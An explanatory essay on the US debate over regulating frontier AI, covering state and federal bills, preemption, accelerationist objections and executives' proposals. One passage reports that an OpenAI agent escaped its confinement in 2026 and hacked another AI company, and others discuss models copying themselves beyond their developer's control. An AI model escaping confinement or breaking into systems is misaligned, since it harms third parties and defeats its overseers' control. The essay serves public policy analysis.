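# How AI industry leaders divide over government regulation of frontier AI

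## What is in dispute: frontier AI and the forms of government oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer questions in most sciences and work through long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI programs did a single job, such as reading X-rays. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

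Since 2023, American politicians, frontier AI developers, and the developers' suppliers and investors have argued over whether the government should oversee frontier developers. They disagree over new rules specifically for frontier models, and over whether the federal government or the states should write them. Hardly anyone involved wants AI to be exempt from all law, and fraud and negligence are already illegal whatever tool a company uses.

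Most existing law that touches AI governs its uses, so a bank or hospital is responsible for what its software does to borrowers or patients. Frontier rules apply earlier, to the company that trains the model, because some dangers don't depend on any one use. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, or guide a novice through making a pathogen, every product built on it may have the same ability. A model that escapes its developer's control could do damage before it has any customers. There is also a political reason to limit the rules to a handful of rich companies, since leaving start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses alone removes one of the easier objections.

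Most lawmakers have settled on computing power as the test for which models to regulate. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that total in just under four months if they ran continuously at full speed. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same figure. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under an earlier federal draft, the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company with revenue below $50 million would not have counted as a frontier developer at all, however large its model.

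Computing power is a crude proxy for danger. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will probably come to miss models that lawmakers meant to cover. But a company can count operations and know before training starts whether the law will apply, and nobody has an equally clean measure of what a model can do.

### Who takes part

The heads of frontier developers, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, run companies that sell access to models by subscription or usage. New rules would bind these companies directly. A delayed release costs them revenue and may let a rival get ahead, but they are also held responsible for accidents.

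Chipmakers, above all Nvidia under Jensen Huang, sell the processors used to train frontier models. Frontier AI rules put few duties on them, though anything that slows training would also slow orders. Venture investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, of the firm Andreessen Horowitz, own stakes in many startups and answer to their own investors. Some of those startups build on frontier models and others compete with them, so the same rule can help some of a firm's investments and hurt others. Politicians answer to voters, and many raise campaign money from the industry they may regulate.

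These roles overlap. Google trains frontier models, designs its own chips and owns part of Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which use its chips. A person's job title is therefore a poor guide to what their company stands to gain or lose from a rule.

### Forms of oversight, from weakest to strongest

Oversight can take at least seven forms, ranging from voluntary commitments, which leave the most to the company's own judgment, to prohibition, which leaves the least. This ranking is rough, because a strict audit may restrict a company more than a lax license does.

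A voluntary commitment is a public promise to a government. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and share what they learned about risks. A company that breaks such a promise faces bad press and perhaps criticism from officials, but no legal penalty.

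Under a transparency law, the company still writes its own safety rules, but it must publish them, and the state can punish it for breaking them. SB 53 is the standard example. A large frontier developer must post a framework that sets out how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it guards its models against theft. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

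SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release. A company could comply fully by publishing a thin framework and following it. The law's effect therefore depends largely on how hard the state presses for detail. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of the law a year after it passed, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices on this will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Two other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original version also barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank,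 groups it with the other two states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus on this form of rule even as the wider politics turned against regulation. That is plausible, since most large developers were already publishing safety frameworks and the laws require little that they had not begun to do.

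Independent audits answer the objection that nobody verifies what a company reports about itself. An outsider checks whether the developer followed its plan, and a developer that refuses the audit breaks the law even if its models are safe. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included such a rule. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), covered developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department and undergo a compliance audit every year. The public would see a redacted report, and copies would go to the US attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in.

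Audits raise the question of who should conduct them and who should pay. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, favors a competitive market of private verifiers. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, he argues that the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so fixed rules would soon be out of date. The risk is that verifiers will compete for developers' business by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. Freedman proposes holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, which would be a good solution, but no one has shown how to do this for disasters that have not happened yet.

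Liability need not tell a company to do anything in advance. The developer pays if its model causes harm, and that prospect is supposed to make it careful. Negligence law already does some of this, but a victim may find it hard to prove what a careful AI developer would have done. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the attorney general sue those who did not. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Partly because of that fight, state legislators moved away from liability and toward transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Liability is also limited because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer long before it had paid for the damage.

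Under pre-release approval, or licensing, a developer may not release a model until a public authority or its delegate has cleared it, much as a drug company must wait for the Food and Drug Administration. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. The current example is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on December 3, 2026. Licensing differs from a power to suspend a dangerous model, which the July FRONTIER Act already contained. With only a suspension power, models are released unless the regulator acts, so an understaffed agency would be too permissive. Under licensing, the same agency would delay releases.

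Limits on pace ("pacing") apply to the speed of development, whereas approval applies to a finished model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House, is the first federal bill to include such limits, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. A federal body could require a company to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford think would let it ban fully automated AI research. They are concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work. Limits on inputs look much easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips but there is no agreed unit of capability.

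Under a prohibition, a company's only obligation is not to build the banned system. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Such a ban needs a legal line between very capable AI and superintelligence, and developers would have strong reasons to dispute where it lies. California may test a temporary ban. State lawmakers introduced a package on December 7 that includes a moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, KTVU reported in *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

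### Preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Both are called preemption. Preemption determines who may make the rules, so it is separate from the order from promises to prohibitions, and a preempting statute can be strict or loose. The most important distinction is whether the federal rules are a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not.

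The federal drafts of 2026 have moved from barring stricter state rules toward setting a minimum standard that states can exceed. In June, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lawyers at DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the wording could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative because of its effect on state law.

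Obernolte and Trahan then split off the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors. Rep. Lori Trahan's office described its preemption as limited to the catastrophic risks that the federal framework covers, leaving intact state power over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. According to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favorable account from the Foundation for American Innovation, the narrower bill would still take precedence over new state laws on third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The last two make up most of what SB 53 does.

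A single bill can also combine strong oversight with preemption of state law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It could win support both from people who want Washington to be able to stop a release and from people who mainly want to get rid of the California statute. So a statement that an executive "supports federal regulation" means little unless it is clear what would happen to state law.

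### The three federal proposals

On December 4, 2026, Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills, none of which had become law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the differences between the bills as follows.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
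|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required | Models must meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary may block one |
| Limits on pace | No | No | Yes |
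| Stronger state laws | Stand | Stand | Stand |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has so far not formally joined the new one, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. In her op-ed *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the November midterms and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

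MONITOR is a licensing regime, though Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it mildly as "commonsense regulations". Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

Transformer rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest proposal, although only MONITOR includes full licensing. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a business whose systems an AI agent had broken into could seek to recover its losses from the agent's developer. The sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, describe the proposal more cautiously than Transformer does. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,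 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Jacobs mentions civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy stresses clear rules and "an outside set of eyes". Beyer was still asking for comments on the text, so the provisions on pace may be changed or dropped.

Timing is the draft's weak point. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft on January 1, 2027, those measures would have begun in July 2028.

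The plan would also give the pacing powers to an agency whose independence is in doubt, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and says its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Evaluators who answer to the president's staff could be stricter or more lenient than the statute requires, depending on the president.

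A quick vote looks unlikely. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses.

### Dated outline

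- July 2023: voluntary commitments at the White House
- September 2024: veto of California's SB 1047
- September 2025: signing of California's SB 53
- December 2025: signing of New York's RAISE Act
- June 2026: Great American AI Act draft; executive order on AI
- July 2026: FRONTIER Act, first version
- September 2026: Senate draft with a duty of care; second executive order; Sanders's superintelligence bill
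- October 2026: leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill; Illinois's SB 315 by now enacted
- November 2026: midterm elections; revised FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act outline
- December 2026: MONITOR Act; SAFE AI Act discussion draft; California moratorium bills

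## The case against new regulation

Accelerationists believe that AI should advance as fast as possible and that new government rules on its development do more harm than good. Some executives who oppose frontier rules accept that a company may have to slow down for safety, and object only to a government or a group of rivals deciding when. They oppose many of the same measures as accelerationists, but for different reasons, so evidence that would persuade one opponent may not persuade another.

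### The older meaning of accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" comes from philosophy. In the 1970s, Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari speculated that the way past capitalism might be to push its disruptive forces further instead of resisting them. Nick Land and others at the University of Warwick took up the idea in the 1990s and imagined capitalism driving technology until AI surpassed and eliminated humanity. The critic Benjamin Noys popularized the word as a name for this thinking in 2010. Left-wing writers later used it for turning capitalist technology against capitalism, and some far-right extremists use it for hastening social collapse through violence, but none of these uses was about AI regulation.

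Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a Silicon Valley movement which holds that many AI systems competing in an open market would be safer than a few under government supervision. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement many of whose members fear that AI could cause human extinction. The earliest known trace of e/acc is a newsletter that four pseudonymous Twitter users published in May 2022. The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon argues from thermodynamics that because the universe tends toward greater entropy, and living things speed this up by using energy, civilization should expand and use as much energy as it can, with AI's help. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a physical tendency gives nobody a reason to assist it, but the movement's claim about safety doesn't depend on that argument.

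Marc Andreessen links the philosophers to the policy debate. He added "e/acc" to his social media profile, and his *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists Land, Beff Jezos and another e/acc author among his "patron saints". The manifesto defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". It also uses Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. Land expected this machine to discard humanity, but Andreessen thinks it "works for us".

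### What Andreessen Horowitz has argued since 2023

Four months before the manifesto, in June 2023, Andreessen's firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argues that human intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to income, so a technology that adds to intelligence should do the same, and building it is "a moral obligation". He rejects four common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, destroy jobs, and worsen inequality. He accepts a fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things. His remedies are to prosecute those people under existing criminal law and to use AI for defense, for example against hackers and engineered diseases. He thinks the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI.

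Andreessen devotes much of the essay to arguing against banning AI or censoring its output. He gives far less attention to milder rules, such as the reporting duties that California enacted two years later in SB 53.

The manifesto is broader and angrier. Andreessen argues that growth is the source of everything good and that technology is the only unlimited source of growth. He says a campaign against technology has gone by names including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle (roughly, the view that a new technology should wait until it is shown to be safe). He isn't calling for lawlessness, but he relies on market discipline, by which he means that sellers who fail their customers must change or go out of business. He also counts monopolies and cartels among his enemies.

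In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, which they call "Little Tech." They promised to support or oppose politicians of any party on that issue alone. AI is a small part of the document. They complain in one line that regulators are about to do to AI what they did to cryptocurrency, and they also object to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains and to officials who stop big companies from buying startups. That last complaint fits poorly with a defense of small firms against big ones, though founders and their investors do rely on such sales to get paid. *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, published in Tech Policy Press, dismissed "Little Tech" as a new catchphrase.

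The firm's position has since become more detailed and more moderate in tone. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, set out the main principle in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He pointed out that no single law governs how people build computers, but someone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it, and he wants the same for AI. In late 2025 the firm asked Congress for a national law. Its paper *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls the choice between innovation and safety a false one and says that Congress "can and should" design a federal framework. In June 2023, by contrast, Andreessen wrote that "we don't even need new laws". The firm now appears to support regulation on certain conditions, one of which is that states do not regulate model development. *Who Regulates AI*, by a16z's lawyers and policy staff, argues that a state that sets rules for how companies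 build models may exceed its constitutional powers, because it would in effect be legislating for the whole country. This reading is contestable, since in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the housing of pigs whose meat is sold there, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

In 2026 a16z's policy staff have mostly talked about the volume of legislation. In the firm's *Catching Up on the Current Moment*, its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, described an "avalanche" of state and federal bills and said that AI policy was moving faster than any other kind of policy he had seen. Perault admitted that he had given too little weight to how much of this legislation was becoming law in the states. In February, Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) quoted current and former aides who said that top White House officials and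 senior Republican congressional staff regularly called McCune before any other outsider about AI policy.

### Four reasons for opposing new rules

Andreessen considers progress a duty, so he thinks anyone who slows it needs a very strong justification. He would presumably hold this view even if China had no AI industry.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes a narrower claim, that the market already serves the purpose of regulation. In September 2026, after several rival executives called for a coordinated slowdown, he answered that "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. He said each company should pace itself until it is confident that it's releasing something the market would appreciate. Market pressure does give companies a reason to fix products that annoy their customers, but it works badly when the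 people harmed aren't customers. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws is worth more to its buyers because of that skill, even though someone could use it to break into a hospital that had no say in the sale. Companies also use models internally before they sell them, when there is no market reaction to learn from.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor. In September he added that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace, and that companies already face "significant liability" for harm. The worry about concentrated power is a serious objection to licensing, which could leave a handful of approved companies in control, but a weak objection to publishing safety plans or reporting accidents. And if each lab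 decides for itself, a few institutions, including Meta, still make the decisions. Huamani noted that Microsoft's Satya Nadella shares the worry about power but welcomes deliberate pacing as long as academics and other countries have a voice in it.

President Trump and David Sacks, the venture investor who became his AI adviser, have argued against regulation by citing competition with China. When Trump took office in January 2025, he rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, saying its requirements threatened American technological leadership. Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He later challenged companies that want a slowdown to slow themselves down, and Trump has since partly changed course. Unlike Andreessen's argument, their original one depends on facts about China, and most of it would no longer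 apply if Beijing agreed to the same limits and inspectors could check its compliance.

Huang and Zuckerberg oppose new rules and would leave the speed of development to each company. Neither is clearly an accelerationist, since both say a company should take the time it needs.

### The common argument

Put together, these positions make up an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Delaying AI costs lives and wealth.
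2. The harms that people fear are speculative, or people can fix them after they occur.
3. Existing law already covers the harms that are real.
4. New rules burden small companies most.
5. Rivals abroad will not wait.

Therefore new rules on AI development do more harm than good. Andreessen has defended all five premises. Huang and Zuckerberg rely mainly on the claim that existing pressures are enough, and Sacks on the claim about rivals. Some premises matter more than others. If frontier AI carries even a modest risk of an irreversible catastrophe, the harm from delay and the burden on startups are small by comparison. Without any such risk, frontier rules have little purpose and almost any drawback counts against them.

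### Does delay cost lives and wealth?

Andreessen writes in the manifesto that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Apart from the word "murder", this is a standard and respectable argument about regulation. Regulators tend to be too cautious because the victims of delay are hard to identify. A drug regulator is blamed for approving a deadly medicine, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good one.

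A writer for Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end. The question about medicine is less persuasive now, because in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a petition, signed by 1,224 AI workers, for regulation to "pace the frontier". Pacing the frontier would probably slow medical progress too, because frontier models are general-purpose, and the model that helps a biologist design a drug may also help a criminal write malware.

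The question about the lives AI might end is much harder to answer. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that frontier AI would soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a rule delays it by six months. About 3 million people would die because of the delay. But some 8 billion people are alive, so in expectation the rule would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Andreessen would answer that the rule wouldn't lower that chance at all. That reply is coherent, but it makes his argument about delay depend on his view of the danger.

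Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and the rest goes to society. If so, the public bears most of the loss when development slows. But a developer may also bear only a small part of the damage when its model causes a disaster, in which case it will spend too little on prevention. Nordhaus's estimate covers only benefits, so it can't show which effect is larger.

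Many of the rules in dispute would also cause very little delay. The main burdens of a transparency law such as SB 53 are staff time and some legal exposure. The premise about delay is mainly an argument against licensing and limits on the pace of development.

### Are the harms speculative or fixable?

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill people "a profound category error". He argued that AI is math and code, and no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He asked people who believed it for a testable hypothesis and some way to tell when the danger was getting close. This was a fair challenge at the time, since most AI systems only produced text when a person asked for it.

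Since then, AI agents have become able to act on their own for long periods, and some have acted against their developers' intentions. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its confinement and hacked another AI company. Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", Semafor reported. A program can do this without being alive if it pursues a task by means its developers failed to rule out. Researchers can test for such behavior by giving a model a task inside a closed environment and recording whether it leaves, which is the kind of test Andreessen said was missing.

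Opponents of regulation can reply that OpenAI noticed the incident and stopped training the model without a law requiring it to. They can call the episode a success for fixing problems after they occur, which is how people made aircraft, elevators and electricity safe. The reply is convincing for harms of that size. But learning from accidents works only if people can still stop the system and repair most of the damage. Neither condition holds for a released pathogen or for a model that has copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control. We can infer little from one hacking incident about how likely such a disaster is, but it's enough to show that loss of control is more than a superstition.

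Andreessen's best historical example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle for stopping reactors, and claims that its inventors designed it for that purpose. That account of its origin is doubtful, because the principle is usually traced to West German clean air policy in the 1970s. The example is still strong, because it shows that caution about an unfamiliar danger can increase the harm from a familiar one. Countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents.

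However, engineers and doctors can now estimate both sides of the comparison for nuclear power, while nobody has a comparable estimate for frontier AI. Opponents of regulation conclude that governments should wait for better evidence. But evidence about accidents inside companies won't appear unless the companies disclose it, so people who think the risks are speculative have a reason to support mandatory incident reports, even if they oppose stronger rules.

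Andreessen also argues that trying to control AI is hopeless, since anyone can learn to write AI software, and stopping them would take a world government that monitors every computer. This is a sound objection to banning AI in general, but a poor one to rules on frontier training, which needs many thousands of specialized chips in large data centers that inspectors can find. His objection becomes somewhat stronger over time, because better methods let developers reproduce an ability with fewer chips. Rules on the frontier can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the extra time.

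### Does existing law cover the real harms?

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was legal. His firm, a16z, has since said in *How Should AI Be Regulated* that civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law, as well as criminal law, should apply when people use AI to break the law, and that agencies should have the money to enforce these laws.

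Existing law covers a great deal but leaves two gaps. First, punishment deters only people who expect to live with it, so it does little to deter a terrorist, and bioweapons law does not help people already infected. Second, criminal law generally requires a guilty person. If an agent breaks into a company's network without being told to, no one may be guilty under hacking laws that require intent. The liability provision in the draft SAFE AI Act would fill part of this second gap.

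Zuckerberg's claim about liability is easier to test, because states have begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

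The suits partly support Zuckerberg's position. Nine states found grounds to sue a frontier developer without waiting for Congress, and the prospect of large damages in several courts at once is a significant incentive for any chief executive. If the states win, it will be hard to claim that AI companies operate outside the law.

But the suits also show the limits of liability as a substitute for frontier rules. They were filed after the alleged injuries, and they involve a product on sale to the public, identifiable victims, and a company that made promises about safety. An internal model that escapes before release has no customers or advertising, so there would be no basis for a claim that the developer misled consumers. A catastrophe would also bankrupt the developer, and beyond that point greater potential harm does not make the threat of damages a stronger deterrent. The evidence so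 far suggests that existing law can reasonably address the everyday harms of chatbots but is poorly suited to the disasters that frontier bills address.

There is also some tension between praising liability and opposing laws that would strengthen it. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both fought SB 1047, the California liability bill that Newsom vetoed. They could argue without contradiction that ordinary negligence law is better than a special statute with vague duties. But negligence by an AI developer is hard to prove, so liability under ordinary law is less certain than Zuckerberg suggested.

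### Do rules burden small companies most?

Perault, who worked on policy at Meta for more than eight years before he joined Andreessen Horowitz, said in an interview with Lawfare that compliance costs on technology development affect large and small companies differently. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of dollars in sales, which a startup with ten employees can't do.

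The best evidence for this argument comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to restrain the largest banks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), cites figures showing that compliance cost the sector more than $50 billion a year and that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Many small banks stopped offering mortgages or other kinds of credit. Abiri supports AI regulation, which makes his concession more persuasive. Andreessen uses Dodd-Frank as his main example of a reform that left the big banks bigger, and argues from it that large AI companies want rules to keep out competitors.

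The obvious objection is that lawmakers have written frontier rules to exclude small companies, as SB 53 does through its thresholds. If a chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second rents for $2 per hour, a training run just large enough to fall under that law costs about $55 million with chips that never idle, and considerably more in practice. A company that can pay this is not a small startup and can afford to publish a safety framework.

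Defenders of startups also argue that regulation could discourage the release of open-weight models, which is a stronger objection than the one about paperwork. Many small companies build on these models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer who might be liable for what strangers do with a model has a reason not to release it, and startups that would have built on it lose out even if the law doesn't cover them. The firm's podcast on regulation makes this case and adds that uncertainty about the rules is already discouraging open releases and pushing builders toward Chinese open models. This is plausible, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, and it's hard to tell how much regulation contributes. The objection applies most strongly to liability and licensing, and only weakly to a duty to report accidents.

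As chips become cheaper, more companies will train models with over 10^26 operations. If the threshold stays fixed at that level, a rule written for five very large companies could eventually cover fifty ordinary businesses. Legislators can prevent this by raising the threshold, but they may neglect to do so. The evidence therefore supports designing rules carefully to protect small companies more than it supports having no rules.

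### Will rivals abroad refuse to wait?

a16z combined the concern for startups with the one about China in its March 2025 advice to the White House, which warned that rules that handicap small companies could surrender American leadership. The argument was popular well beyond the opponents of regulation. In the same month OpenAI told the White House that burdensome state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models on similar grounds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who supports binding rules, told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. Anthropic has therefore used a version of the premise too, though against a one-sided pause and not against oversight as such.

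Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, offers the most thorough criticism. He argues that the case for deregulating to beat China depends on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead, that regulation slows development enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index for 2025 as evidence that leads in AI are short. On a ranking by users who compare chatbot answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by only 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Both gaps narrowed while the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity and far more private investment. These figures somewhat overstate the convergence,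 because the best models were all scoring near the maximum on MMLU by then, which forces the gap between them to shrink. The figures are also nearly two years old, but the conclusion has held up. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models.

Abiri's evidence that regulation needn't slow companies down is weaker. He notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge fees and set deadlines. That shows that a well-funded regulator is faster than a poorly funded one, but not that review is faster than no review. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He is probably right that good transparency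 rules can impose little burden, but he hasn't shown that this is true of licensing.

He is more convincing on China's own behavior. China has had binding rules for generative AI since July 2023, although Sacks assumed that Beijing would "obviously" not restrain its companies. The rules include security assessments before public release, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials completed one. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). But these rules don't show that China would accept American-style limits, because China regulates AI when it suits the government. The 2023 rules focus heavily on political content, and officials dropped a plan for blanket licensing from the final version because, by most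 accounts, they wanted the industry to grow.

Both sides can use the shortness of America's lead as evidence. Sacks's supporters could say that if America is only a few months ahead, a regulator that delays every release by half a year might end that lead. Abiri answers that a lead of a few months isn't worth permanent risks. Who is right depends on what a country can do with those months. If AI improves steadily, a small lead brings only some commercial and military advantage. If AI systems begin to build much better successors, a small lead could become decisive, which makes falling behind more dangerous. But developers would also be most likely to lose control of a model during that period, which strengthens the case for oversight.

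Access to chips probably matters more to the US lead over China than most of the rules now under discussion. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a 2026 article in The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centers. Publishing a safety plan or admitting an auditor would delay an American developer far less, but a long wait for licenses or strict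 use of the SAFE AI Act's powers over the pace of development might delay it that much.

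## The case for oversight made by the heads of AI companies

In June and July 2026, the heads of three frontier developers each published a plan for governing the models they build. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal agency modeled on aviation regulation, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would mostly fund. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, all three want outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, and none wants a broad crackdown on AI.

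In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he waited until 2026 to ask for more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't say how, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy, where rigid requirements could mean that 95% of the compliance work went to things that hardly mattered. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a strong ability to attack computer systems, persuaded him that the risks had arrived.

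The federal government had also begun to intervene without a statute. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models, and OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A company that expects intervention anyway has good reason to prefer written rules to improvised orders.

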